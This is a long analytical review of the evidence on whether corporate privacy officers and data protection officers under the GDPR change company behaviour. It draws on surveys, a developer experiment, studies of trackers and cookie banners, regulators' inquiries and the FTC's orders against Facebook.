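The answers on data minimisation were less encouraging. Forty-three percent of the developers said they occasionally or often collected as much personal data as possible in case they needed it later, and 38 percent said they did not. Ayalon and colleagues left an item about "anti-privacy behavior", apparently this one, out of their final model, so the model provides little evidence on whether a better climate leads developers to collect less.

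The survey was also cross-sectional, meaning that each developer answered it only once. Ayalon and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can say about causes. A good climate might improve developers' attitudes, but developers who already care about privacy might also seek out companies with a good climate, or notice their managers' efforts more. Some people also tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say, which raises all their scores together. The statistical model can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers choose the direction of each effect before they fit the model to the data.

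Self-reports add a further problem, since a developer may sincerely claim to restrict access to personal data when the code does not. Following the same developers before and after their company appointed a privacy officer would help with the first problem, but the second requires someone to read the code.

### Thirty developers and an expert

Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *"Sorry for bugging you so much"*, did read the code. They paid 30 professional developers in Germany €315 each to work for up to five hours on an app for booking doctors' appointments. Three of the tasks raised privacy problems:

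- When a patient asked for their data to be deleted, the developer also had to remove it from the backups.
- A search tool for doctors had to avoid revealing the records of other doctors' patients.
- A tool for emailing advertisements had to check that users had consented.

The researchers randomly assigned ten developers to each of three groups. The first group received instructions that didn't mention privacy. The second group's instructions told them to comply with privacy law. The third group received the same instructions as the second and could also ask a certified data protection officer questions by chat. Each group had 30 chances to produce compliant work.

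| Group | Fully compliant | Partly compliant |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of privacy | 1 | 2 |
| Told to comply | 3 | 3 |
| Told to comply, with an expert available | 7 | 1 |

Only 11 of the 90 attempts were fully compliant, but the other 79 include unfinished tasks as well as working features that would have broken the law. Many developers who got a feature working had still ignored the privacy problem. None of the 13 working email tools checked for consent, although two developers who ran out of time had started to build a check.

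When the researchers interviewed them afterwards, 28 of the 30 said that doctors shouldn't be able to see every patient's data, but only six had fully prevented it. They had put working features first. When asked about privacy, many talked about encryption and hackers, much like the developers in Hadar's study.

Only four of the ten developers with access to the expert asked anything. One of the others was "kind of afraid of asking too much", and the developer who used the chat most apologised for "bugging" the expert. The four who asked produced five of their group's seven fully compliant solutions. The advice may have helped, but more careful developers may also have been more likely to ask. One of the four removed a patient's data from the backups and told the expert only afterwards.

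Each group had only ten people, so chance could explain some of the difference between the groups. The developers were also working on unfamiliar software for a company that didn't exist, with no colleagues to consult. Most importantly, nobody reviewed their work before a launch, so the experiment tested optional advice. A company that required every feature to pass a privacy review might have caught many of the same mistakes.

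### What an officer can build into a product

The interviews make premise 3 plausible for companies where privacy staff see designs early and check the finished product. They don't establish it, because none of these studies compared products made with and without a strong privacy officer. Bamberger and Mulligan did not measure privacy outcomes, although Samarin and colleagues credit them with finding better ones at companies that embedded privacy staff in business units.

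The laboratory study suggests which methods are likely to work. An officer who waits for questions will mostly hear from people who already suspect a problem. A required review also reaches people who don't, provided the reviewer looks at what the product does and can delay the launch.

A privacy officer can also make it easier for developers to comply. Five of the six developers who fully protected patients' records in the search tool reused a permission system already in the app. The app had no such system for advertising consent, and almost everyone failed that part. If Brightsleep's privacy officer persuaded engineers to build one component that turned exact coordinates into a city, developers could use it in later features even if they never thought about privacy.

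Pallas, Koerner and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Engineering From Principles to Practice*, recommend tools of this kind and give a legal reason for building them. The GDPR's duty to design for privacy takes account of the state of the art and the cost. A technique that is expensive and hard to install may not be required, but a company has less excuse for not using it once a cheap and reliable version is widely available. Engineers can therefore raise the legal standard by building such versions.

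The developers wanted clear instructions, with examples of what to do and what to avoid. Even the one who had asked the expert the most questions would have preferred more precise answers. Crozier's experts would have been reluctant to give such answers. But a precise instruction, such as to store the city and delete it after a day, also reaches the engineers who would have been too embarrassed to ask.

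## Surveys of data protection officers under the GDPR

Before 2018, many EU countries did not require companies to appoint a data protection officer (DPO). The GDPR made the post compulsory for many organisations in every member state. By 2023 more than 700,000 organisations had registered a DPO, according to IAPP research cited in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators.

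There are far fewer DPOs than that, because one person can serve a whole group of companies or work for many clients as an outside contractor. The figure also doesn't measure whether anyone listens to DPOs.

### What the law gives a DPO

Every public authority needs a DPO, except courts acting in their judicial role. So does any organisation whose core activities involve monitoring people regularly and systematically on a large scale, or processing sensitive data such as health records on a large scale. Brightsleep monitors its users every night, so it would need a DPO once it had enough users for the monitoring to count as "large scale", a term the GDPR doesn't define.

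The company must give the DPO resources, direct access to top management and freedom from instructions, and must involve the DPO in all data protection issues in good time. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

DPOs may hold a second job in the company unless it creates a conflict of interests. *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) concerned a DPO who also chaired a works council. The EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict may exist if the other job involves deciding why and how the company uses personal data. The DPO would then be checking their own decisions. National courts must decide each case by looking at how the company is organised.

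The ruling limits how powerful a DPO can become. A DPO could not run the team that decides what Brightsleep does with locations, as an American CPO could. Bamberger and Mulligan treated a seat in senior management as a sign of a strong officer, but the EDPB listed it among possible conflicts of interest. In seven countries, more than 20 percent of the respondents to the regulators' inquiry put their DPO in the highest management. It is less clear whether a DPO may hold a veto, like the German privacy office whose approval was required to fund new software. An officer who must approve every project has some share in deciding how the company uses data, even without designing the projects.

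In *Leistritz* (2022), a company had dismissed its DPO, citing a reorganisation. The GDPR forbids a company to dismiss a DPO for doing the job, but not for other reasons. German law went further and required a serious reason for dismissing a DPO whom the company was obliged to appoint. The court let Germany keep this rule, provided that it didn't protect DPOs who were unqualified or failed to do their work. In a country without such a rule, a company that wants to get rid of an awkward DPO may only need a plausible reorganisation.

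### Vague duties, paperwork and fines together

The GDPR is a poor test of whether vague law strengthens privacy officers, because it combines vague duties with detailed ones. It requires "appropriate" technical and organisational measures, and somebody has to decide what is appropriate. It also requires records of how the company uses data, and a contract with prescribed contents for every supplier that handles the data. The maximum fines are large, and the law protects the post of data protection officer (DPO). If DPOs gained influence after 2018, the vague duties, the fines or the protected post could each explain it.

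Comparing countries over time might help separate these causes. French and Spanish companies lost the general duty to notify regulators and had to judge more for themselves, while German companies had long had DPOs and broad duties. If vague law increases officers' influence, French and Spanish officers should have gained more of it than German ones.

The regulators' inquiry can't show whether they did. The French regulator and Bavaria's regulator for private companies each formally investigated a small number of organisations, while the Spanish regulator sent a questionnaire to every DPO registered with it. Any difference between the countries' results could come from this difference in method.

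### The regulators' inquiry

In 2023, 25 regulators contacted 61,962 organisations and DPOs, and 17,490 replied. Only 2,382 of the replies came from DPOs. Because one regulator processed 10,257 replies and another ten, the EDPB averaged the national percentages instead of pooling the answers, which gives a country with ten replies the same weight as one with thousands.

Organisations described their DPOs' position more favourably than DPOs did.

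| Answer | Organisations | DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| The DPO is consulted on data protection issues every time | 28% | 21% |
| The DPO always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
| The organisation follows the DPO's opinions "very well" | 61% | 47% |

Most regulators contacted either organisations or DPOs but not both, so the two columns mostly cover different countries. Still, the gap is consistent with employers wanting to look good to their regulator. The EDPB also noticed that answers about compliance were generally more favourable in formal investigations than in large anonymous surveys.

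Even the DPOs' answers are hard to interpret. If Brightsleep's DPO recommends only what executives have already decided to do, the company can truthfully say it follows the DPO's opinions very well. Cases where it rejected the advice would be more informative. On average, only 36 percent of respondents said their organisation always recorded its reasons for rejecting advice, and 26 percent gave no answer, so in many organisations an outsider couldn't find out why management had overruled the DPO.

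Other answers show that practice fell short of the law. In the median country, 14 percent of respondents said the DPO received instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids. An average of 17 percent did not expect the DPO to report to top management at all, and 45 percent expected a report only once or twice a year. One regulator found organisation charts on which only a dotted line connected the DPO to top management.

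Few respondents, from zero to 4.35 percent depending on the country, reported that a DPO had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. But employers had little reason to admit this, and management has no reason to retaliate against a DPO who never objects. One regulator warned that a DPO might hesitate to criticise an organisation that controls the DPO's budget. In the median country, fewer than half of the DPOs with a budget managed it themselves.

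DPOs do get some support from regulators. The Belgian regulator issued eight decisions about the role between April 2020 and August 2023, including on conflicts of interest and failure to involve the DPO. The Polish regulator imposed a fine in a case where an organisation had left its DPO out of its data processing. In the Netherlands, however, the DPO's position had mostly counted as an aggravating circumstance in cases about something else.

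Ten of the regulators had a generally positive impression of the results, while four thought awareness and compliance were too low. EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), the page announcing the results, called them "encouraging" but added that too many DPOs still lacked adequate support. That seems a fair description of the posts, but the questionnaire had no question about whether a DPO had ever stopped a project.

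### Assessments with a known result

The privacy group noyb asked more directly whether compliance work affects decisions. It is not a neutral sponsor, having filed around 800 enforcement cases against companies, including Google and Facebook, according to PPC Land's *GDPR pros want less paperwork, not fewer rights*. It recruited respondents in July 2025 through its social media accounts and newsletter, and received 1,190 responses. Noyb's *Evidence-Based GDPR Optimisation* (2026) uses the 510 responses from people who answered at least three-quarters of the questions and whose employers were subject to the GDPR. Most of these people were DPOs, data protection managers or consultants, and most worked for organisations with 500 or more employees.

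Among respondents working for companies that decide how to use personal data, 82 percent thought that current risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. If they are right, a company can have its DPO advise on an assessment, file it, and launch the product as planned. This agrees with Waldman's interviews about symbolic compliance. People who follow noyb may be unusually critical of companies, but many of these respondents advise on such assessments for a living and would have reason to defend them.

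The respondents also wanted rules that needed less interpretation. Ninety-one percent favored a list of banned uses of data, and 83 percent favored a list of approved uses. A DPO may prefer a ban because it is easier to tell a sales team that the law forbids a deal than that the deal is probably not "appropriate". The question may also have encouraged agreement, since few people oppose a list that could save them work.

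noyb reports a common complaint that large companies can turn flexible wording to their advantage, while small ones lack the resources to do so. Vague law could therefore increase the value of a privacy office in a large company without making the company more careful.

Respondents' estimates of their weekly hours added up to more than anyone could realistically work, so noyb used them only to compare tasks. Keeping records took a lot of time, and in companies with fewer than 250 employees, 43 percent of respondents said they spent over a fifth of their time on it. Respondents were divided over how much the records protected people.

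### Budgets, staff and rank

The IAPP's surveys measure staffing and budgets, and its latest published budget figures are in the *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024). Privacy teams grew by 11.7 percent in 2022, 6.3 percent in 2023 and 5.7 percent in 2024. The median budget stayed at $375,000 in all three years, so inflation reduced what it could buy. The average was $1.75 million because a few very large companies spend far more than the rest.

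A company can promote its privacy officer without giving the officer more staff or more say over products. In 2024, 84 percent of respondents said that their organisation's most senior privacy employee was a director or higher, up from 77 percent a year earlier. About a quarter said this person was in the top two levels of management, and more than a third said the person reported to the general counsel or head of legal. Yet 31 percent complained that privacy lacked representation at senior levels, and 56 percent complained that budgets were too tight.

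About 70 percent of respondents at European organisations reported having at least one DPO, compared with 40 percent at North American ones, but the median budget was lower in Europe, at $225,000 compared with $562,500. Differences in company size may explain part of the budget gap, but a legal duty to appoint an officer evidently doesn't guarantee a large budget.

Only one in five respondents said their organisation had changed its approach to privacy because of enforcement or litigation against someone else, which is the kind of change a privacy officer's forecast is supposed to prompt. Those with budgets over $2 million were the most likely to have changed their approach in response to a case, whether their own or someone else's.

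In *Why is it still so hard to get corporate buy-in for privacy*, the privacy lawyer Odia Kagan (2026) describes the same mechanism and why it often fails. Kagan says executives ask to see a company in their own industry that "got hit", and the conversation "changes overnight" once a competitor is sued. Kagan also thinks executives neglect privacy partly because the law is so complicated, whereas antitrust law has bright lines. Kagan calls the European DPO with access to the board a model, but thinks executives' willingness to listen matters more than the formal structure.

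More recent figures suggest that privacy teams have begun to shrink. The median privacy staff fell from eight in 2025 to five in 2026, according to ISACA (2026), an association of information technology professionals. Different people may have answered in the two years, so the actual fall could be smaller. Half of the more than 1,800 respondents worldwide expected budget cuts within a year, but 56 percent thought their board gave privacy adequate priority. IDM's *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard* adds that respondents whose organisation had a CPO were more likely to think so. A CPO may persuade the board to prioritise privacy, or a board that already cares about privacy may be more willing to appoint one.

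Both associations depend on the profession they survey. The IAPP trains and certifies privacy staff, and it concluded that investing in professional staff makes organisations more confident in their compliance. It drew the about 600 respondents for its later survey, *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025), from its own members. Such samples are unlikely to include companies that never hired a privacy officer.

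### Privacy jobs that include AI

Some of the rise in rank may reflect new duties. In the IAPP's 2024 survey, 80 percent of respondents had taken on work outside privacy, most often overseeing AI. Over half worked in teams responsible for AI governance, the internal rules and checks for AI systems.

Job advertisements provide evidence that doesn't depend on what privacy officers say about themselves. For *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, three researchers at the University of Illinois collected American postings from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. They kept 1,143 that had a relevant title and described specific privacy duties. Of these, 51 percent mentioned artificial intelligence, and 68 job titles contained "AI", including "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance".

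The researchers also used software to group the postings by the words they shared. AI terms appeared in several of the 18 groups, including legal work, risk monitoring and data management, which suggests employers were adding AI to many kinds of privacy job. But the researchers searched for privacy titles, so they could not tell whether companies were also creating separate AI governance jobs. The 51 percent may also include employers who mentioned AI only to describe their own products. The postings mentioned an AI governance certificate 16 times, compared with 373 times for the most common privacy certificate.

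Although every job was in the United States, the law employers named most often in the postings was the GDPR, followed by the federal health privacy law and California's privacy statute. Employers seem to want people who know particular statutes at least as much as they want people who can interpret a general ban on unfairness.

AI could strengthen privacy officers by giving them a new and unsettled area to interpret. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Adapting the Privacy Profession to Changing Times* calls the extra work a potential "gift", because executives already care about AI and will listen to whoever oversees it. However, 21 percent of the IAPP's respondents said their organisation's wish to use AI was pushing aside efforts to collect less data. An officer responsible for both AI and limiting data collection may be under pressure to help the AI project succeed.

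### Proposals to loosen the rules

When noyb published its survey in March 2026, the European Commission's plan to simplify the GDPR, called the Digital Omnibus, was still a proposal. It would limit people's right to see their data, relax the rules on automated decisions, and require companies to tell regulators only about "high risk" data breaches. None of the changes that noyb discusses would affect the DPO's own position.

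The change to breach notices could still weaken DPOs, even if their legal protection stays the same. German officers told Bamberger and Mulligan that breach disclosure laws had strengthened their position. If they were right, DPOs should lose some influence when regulators hear about fewer breaches. noyb's respondents did not consider breach notices a major burden, so the change might save companies little work.

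Executives may react before any law changes. Kagan reports that some people already take the Omnibus as a sign that Europe is easing enforcement, which gives them an argument against spending on privacy. But in IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025 Responding to Deregulation* (2025), 87 percent of respondents named reputation as a motive for this kind of work and 79 percent named consumers' expectations. If those motives are as strong as respondents think, looser rules should make little difference.

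Germany could provide a cleaner test. Its national law requires DPOs in some companies that the GDPR exempts, and proposals to loosen that duty would let those companies choose. Some would probably keep their DPOs, since about 14 percent of the replies to the EDPB's inquiry concerned a DPO appointed voluntarily. Researchers could compare these companies with similar ones that the GDPR still required to have a DPO. If the companies free to choose dropped their DPOs or stopped consulting them, the legal duty had been supporting the post, whereas companies that kept their DPOs and continued to change projects on their advice must have had their own reasons to listen.

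## Measured changes in company behaviour after the GDPR

Outsiders can partly check whether companies collect less data, which surveys of DPOs can't show. Many web pages contain trackers, software that collects data about visitors for advertising and other purposes. For a tracker to work, the visitor's browser has to contact the tracking company's server, and researchers can record that contact. Researchers have also studied cookie banners and one cloud provider's records of how much data its customers store.

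### Separating the law from the trend

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) followed 294 online publishers from May 2017 to December 2019, using reports from real users' browsers. The average EU publisher had more trackers after the GDPR took effect than before. But tracking was also growing outside the EU, so the increase doesn't show that the law failed. To measure the law's effect, the researchers had to estimate how much tracking would have grown in the EU without it.

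The usual method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in a group the law covers and subtracts the change over the same period in a group it doesn't cover.

| Average trackers per publisher | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU publishers | 16.6 | 22.8 | +6.2 |
| Non-EU publishers | 9.3 | 19.4 | +10.1 |

Subtracting the second change from the first gives −3.9. Miller and colleagues therefore estimate that EU publishers had about four fewer trackers than they would have had without the GDPR, a reduction of 14.8 percent.

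The calculation assumes that both groups would have added the same number of trackers without the GDPR. Non-EU publishers started with far fewer and more than doubled them. If EU publishers would also have doubled theirs, to about 35, then the law reduced the number by about a third. But when the researchers included 29,735 publishers, many of which they couldn't follow for the whole period, the estimated effect shrank to about one tracker. The GDPR probably slowed the growth of tracking, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

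The method also needs a comparison group unaffected by the law, which is hard to find because the GDPR covers companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. An American publisher may also apply one cautious policy to all its users. This kind of spillover makes the estimated effect too small. If the GDPR led each non-EU publisher to add two fewer trackers than it otherwise would have, the true effect on EU publishers would be about six fewer trackers instead of four.

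Other spillovers exaggerate the estimated effect. If a company moves its European data to American servers, the European total falls and the American total rises, although the company has as much data as before. Miller and colleagues tried to limit spillover by comparing EU users of EU sites with American users of non-EU sites, and still found a reduction of about 2.9 trackers.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) relies on timing because it has no clean comparison group. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018 through a connection that made them look like a French user. Little else is likely to change in a single week, so a sudden drop right after the GDPR's deadline was probably due to the law. The results for later months are harder to interpret.

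### Privacy policies and cookie banners

Visible signs of compliance appeared quickly. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) covered 6,579 popular websites in all 28 countries then in the EU. By the GDPR deadline, 84.5 percent had a privacy policy, and 72.6 percent of the sites that already had one updated it around that time. Cookie notices appeared on 62.1 percent of sites, 16 percent more than in January.

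However, the law on cookies had hardly changed. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the EU began requiring consent in 2009, and that its Court of Justice later held that the old definition of consent was as strict as the new one. Nouwens and colleagues think websites rushed to comply because they feared fines. If so, the websites responded to a larger penalty for breaking much the same rule, which supports Bamberger and Mulligan's argument about enforcement but does not test their argument about vagueness.

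Many of the new banners offered little choice. Nouwens and colleagues report that in an earlier study, *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), only 13 percent of banners had a reject button on the first screen and 56 percent had boxes ticked in advance. In an experiment, removing the reject button from the first screen raised acceptance from 55 to 77 percent. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research, describes a check of consent notices on 300 news sites, which found manipulative designs on 297 of them.

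For their 2025 study, Nouwens and colleagues examined 254,148 websites in 31 countries. They counted a banner as minimally compliant if it met three conditions:

- The first screen offered accept and reject options of similar prominence.
- No optional boxes were already ticked.
- Users could choose which purposes to allow.

Only 15 percent of banners passed. Most failed because their first screen had no reject option. On that screen, 88 percent of banners had an accept option and 45 percent had a reject option. A website could install a banner, the most familiar sign of compliance, without giving visitors the choice the law required.

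Cookie banners have improved, though. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived web pages to follow 2,479 European sites that had a banner throughout the study period. The share offering both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.9 percent in September 2018 to 30.7 percent in September 2024. The study's software missed about half of all banners, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Most of the improvement came in 2022 and 2024, long after the GDPR deadline.

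Dimova and colleagues warn that websites still commonly ignore users' choices, so tracking may continue even after a user clicks "reject". A study of banner designs can't detect this.

### Trackers and stored data

Johnson and colleagues counted the outside vendors that each website used for services such as advertising, audience measurement and hosting. One week after the GDPR deadline, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors, and three-quarters of the drop came within two days. By the end of 2018 the total had returned to its earlier level. The number of advertising vendors fell by 24 percent at first and was still down 6 percent at the end of the year.

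The rebound looks like symbolic compliance, with websites dropping vendors while regulators were watching and then bringing them back. But the number of vendors per website had been growing for more than a decade, and it might have been even higher by December without the GDPR. Miller and colleagues found slower growth over a longer period, which fits the second explanation.

Part of the initial drop may also come from how trackers are measured. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) points out that a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, usually sees each page as a first-time visitor who hasn't accepted anything. If a site starts waiting for consent before loading its trackers, the crawler records a fall, even if most visitors then click "accept" and get the same trackers as before. Waiting for consent is still an improvement, since the GDPR permits tracking with valid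 consent, but it is a smaller one than removing the trackers. *RegTrack* (2026) tests different consent choices, user locations and hosting countries in the same experiment, which should help separate these effects.

Miller and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using data from real users. In their data, which end in 2019, the number of trackers that collect and share personal data fell by 2.2 per publisher relative to the comparison group, while the number of advertising trackers changed little. In HEC Paris' *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?* (2025), Miller concludes that the infrastructure for collecting and sharing data remains largely intact.

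Website studies show what companies collect from visitors but not how much they keep. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used a large cloud provider's records to compare about 16,300 European firms with 16,400 American ones. They allowed for different trends by industry and by how much each firm had used the cloud before the law. European firms stored about 12 percent less data than expected in the first year after the GDPR and about 23 percent less in the second. Computing fell by about 14 percent. These percentages are converted from differences in logarithms of 0.129, 0.257 and 0.154.

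The main analysis stops in March 2020 to exclude the pandemic. When the researchers added three more quarters, the effects seemed to level off instead of disappearing. European firms may have expanded their storage more slowly than American firms did, without deleting anything.

Cloud storage records are the best evidence that companies did more than produce paperwork, because providers charge for the storage a customer actually uses, regardless of its privacy policy. The researchers also checked that firms hadn't moved their data to another provider. But the records don't show what kind of data firms stored, so a firm could have cut back on machine logs while keeping every customer's location.

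The largest fall was among manufacturers. Demirer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may have been less sophisticated about data and complied by using less of it. If so, expertise could have the opposite effect to the one privacy advocates hope for, because a good privacy officer might show a company how to lawfully keep data that a nervous company without one would give up. Similarly, when Brightsleep's officer reduced its uncertainty about the law, the company found that it could take less care.

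### Costs and lost competitors

Demirer and colleagues estimate from firms' storage choices that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 22 percent. Data make up a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, or about €18 billion a year across the industries they studied. Larger firms faced smaller increases in the cost of data. These figures do not include the value of better privacy.

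Demirer and colleagues also cite Janssen and others, who found that the GDPR drove apps out of the market and discouraged new ones. An app that closes stops collecting data, so exits can improve privacy without any privacy officer changing a product. Whether customers are better off depends on what the app did with their data and how useful it was. The same review cites Aridor, Che and Salz, who found that companies used tracking tools less, but the data advertisers could still get became more valuable on average.

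Johnson and colleagues found that the market for website vendors became 17 percent more concentrated in the week after the deadline, because websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially Google and Facebook. Concentration among advertising vendors rose 25 percent. By the end of the year, overall concentration had returned to normal, but concentration in advertising was still 6 percent higher. A cautious lawyer might well recommend a famous supplier over an obscure one, which could protect the website from blame without protecting its visitors. Miller and colleagues, who studied a longer period, found no such advantage for large providers. Trackers from providers with a high market share also fell relative to the comparison group.

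### Fines and what websites did next

The GDPR's maximum fines are far larger than most actual ones. Demirer and colleagues compiled a list of 1,730 public fines totalling more than €3 billion. Two fines, against Meta and Amazon, made up about €1.9 billion of that, and a quarter of the fines were under €2,000. Many fines never become public, so the real total is probably higher.

Enforcement is uneven partly because it depends on national regulators. When a company operates across borders, the regulator in the country of its main establishment takes the lead. In a 2020 survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 21 of 30 regulators said they did not have enough staff, money or technology. No regulator fined a website over cookies under the GDPR until the end of 2020, two and a half years after the deadline. By then, websites had settled on their own idea of what the law required, much as Edelman's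 theory would predict.

Dimova and colleagues compared cookie cases and fines with the share of banners that had a reject option. The table covers selected countries, and a dash means the researchers found none.

| Country | Cookie cases | Total fines | Regulator's first guidance | Banners with a reject option, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | – | 2020 | 61% |
| Austria | 19 | – | 2023 | 44% |
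| Spain | 74 | €37.0 million | 2019 | 43% |
| Slovakia | – | – | – | 43% |
| France | 43 | €645.3 million | 2020 | 42% |
| Ireland | 4 | €225.0 million | 2020 | 40% |
| Poland | 2 | €40,000 | – | 20% |
| Lithuania | – | – | – | 14% |

Across 23 countries, compliance had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of cases and 0.62 with whether the regulator had published guidance (1 would be a perfect match). Neither figure shows that regulators caused the improvement, because a country that takes privacy seriously may have both a busier regulator and more careful companies. Denmark also looks less impressive on a stricter test by Nouwens and colleagues, who found that only 17 percent of its banners met their minimum standard, compared with 28 percent in Spain.

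The timing of changes in France is better evidence that fines affect compliance. At the end of 2021, the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could not refuse cookies as easily as accept them. Dimova and colleagues found that 16 percent more French sites were compliant by March 2022 and another 22 percent by September. They saw no similar jump after the CNIL published its recommendations or when the grace period for following them ended in March 2021. One of the researchers works at the CNIL, but anyone can check the archived pages used in the study.

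Complaints had a similar effect without any fine. In May 2021 noyb challenged about 500 websites that used banners from the company OneTrust. By August, 42 percent of these sites had fixed the problems. Dimova and colleagues found that the share of all OneTrust banners in their study with a reject option rose from 33 percent in March 2021 to 47 percent in December 2022.

Nouwens and colleagues, by contrast, found no detectable effect of fines when they compared countries at a single point in time. Guidance was associated with only a 2.8 percentage point rise in compliance. They warn that their list of fines was incomplete and that the result doesn't prove fines are ineffective. Spillover between countries could also explain the result. Google changed its banner across the EU after the French decision, so a French fine may have improved websites in countries that had issued none. Dimova and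 colleagues suggest that this happened in Slovakia.

The company that supplied the banner accounted for 17.8 percent of the variation in compliance, compared with less than 1 percent for guidance. Of the banners supplied by Shopify, 65 percent met the minimum, compared with 8 percent of those from CookieYes. Dimova and colleagues nevertheless credit website owners with most of the improvement over time, because sites that built their own banners improved in the same periods. An officer who chose a better supplier, or changed the supplier's settings, could therefore make a difference that outsiders could measure.

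The link with enforcement is weaker for stored data. Demirer and colleagues found that it fell somewhat more in countries whose regulators had a reputation for strictness, but chance could easily explain the difference. They also measured strictness using a survey of companies published in 2008, ten years before the GDPR took effect.

The French case suggests that companies respond to a duty that is clear and expensive to ignore. The GDPR's requirement that consent be "freely given" is vague, but the CNIL had turned it into an instruction that a web designer could carry out in an afternoon. A website owner who read about Google's fine could add a button without consulting a privacy officer.

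Companies still need an expert for some questions. The French regulator treats closing a banner as a refusal, the Swedish regulator doesn't, and the Danish regulator objects to green accept buttons. A company that operates in all three countries has to decide whether to use one banner or three. Regulators are also still enforcing the rules. The Dutch regulator has issued more than 200 warnings since April 2025, according to *Beyond the banner*, a client note from the law firm Hogan Lovells.

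### Measuring the officer as well as the company

These studies measure companies' conduct but rarely examine who was responsible for privacy. Miller and colleagues had data on publishers' trackers, and Demirer and colleagues had data on firms' industry and size, but neither data set shows whether a company had a DPO who could delay a launch. Demirer and colleagues also excluded multinationals, because the GDPR covered only part of those companies' data. Many of the leading officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed worked at multinationals.

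The results are therefore only indirect evidence on whether vague but enforced law gave privacy officers authority (premise 2) and whether that authority changed products (premise 3). Even a perfect estimate of the GDPR's effect would not separate the work of privacy officers from that of frightened executives, outside lawyers and suppliers of consent banners.

A better study would start with the regulators' registers of DPOs and choose several hundred companies with popular apps or websites. Interviewers would judge how much power each DPO had, and check the DPO's account against documents and an interview with an engineer. Each month, other researchers who didn't know the interview results would record what data each app or website sent to third parties before users chose whether to consent, after they refused and after they accepted.

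Companies that already care about privacy are more likely to appoint strong DPOs, so the researchers would measure how much companies with strong DPOs and companies with weak ones changed after a regulator punished some other company, rather than simply comparing the two groups. This is difference-in-differences again, with the DPO's power in place of the company's location. They could also follow companies whose strong DPO retired to see whether old trackers came back.

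To test premise 2, the study would need to compare regulatory decisions that demand something specific, such as a reject button, with decisions that enforce a broad duty, such as collecting no more data than necessary. If vagueness gives officers their authority, companies with strong DPOs should improve more than other companies mainly after the second kind. If the difference were equally large after both kinds, enforcement would matter but vagueness would not. If there were no difference after either, premise 3 would be doubtful.

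The sample would have to be fairly large. If 60 percent of companies with strong DPOs changed their conduct after a decision, compared with 40 percent of the others, researchers would need about 95 companies in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Dimova and colleagues had only 81 French sites with a banner throughout their study, before any division by type of officer. Companies with weak DPOs would also be the least likely to volunteer. Regulators could avoid relying on volunteers by adding the questions to their next formal inquiry and testing the same companies' websites themselves.

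## Cases in which privacy staff clashed with management

Open conflicts between privacy staff and executives sometimes reveal who inside a company insisted on a privacy protection, which a fall in the number of trackers on its website doesn't show. The public records of such conflicts at Facebook and Twitter are unusually full, partly because both companies were under FTC consent orders and investigators could demand documents and question staff.

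### Facebook's first order

The 2012 order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how it shared personal information and required it to run a reasonable privacy program. Facebook's main privacy settings page had warned users that apps used by their friends could receive information they shared with those friends. According to the FTC, Facebook broke the order about four months after it became final, when it removed this warning but kept sharing the data. To stop this, even users who chose the strictest settings had to find a separate page for apps and opt out there.

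The FTC also alleged that Facebook didn't screen app developers before giving them data. When developers broke Facebook's rules, the FTC said, the company's response often depended on whether it made money from them. A privacy officer who wanted to cut off a valuable developer would therefore have been asking Facebook to give up revenue. The FTC's announcement doesn't mention anyone who tried, so it is unclear whether privacy staff objected and were overruled or never objected.

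Outside assessors were supposed to catch such failures. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, whose report for February 2015 to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". CBS News points out that Facebook executives learned in December 2015 that the data analytics company Cambridge Analytica had misappropriated users' information. EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report, puts the number of affected users at 87 million.

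It isn't clear whether Facebook told PwC about the episode. If it didn't, PwC was depending on the people it was supposed to check. If it did, PwC still didn't treat it as a sign that the controls had failed. Executives could have shown a clean report to any employee who said the program was weak, so the assessment may have made an internal critic's job harder. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner quoted by the Daily Herald, said the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

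### The $5 billion order

In 2018, months after the scandal broke, the critic who wrote for the IAPP doubted that the FTC could get a significant penalty under the first order. A Facebook lawyer who had studied the agency's earlier fines might have agreed. But in July 2019 Facebook settled for $5 billion, roughly 33 days of its 2018 revenue. Google's fine in 2012 was equal to five hours of its revenue.

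The new order also changed who could remove Facebook's privacy officers. According to the FTC, Facebook had to create a privacy committee of independent directors and designate compliance officers to run its privacy program. Only the committee could remove those officers, so Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could not fire them. Zuckerberg and the officers each had to certify every quarter that the company was following the program, and anyone who signed a false certification could face civil or criminal penalties.

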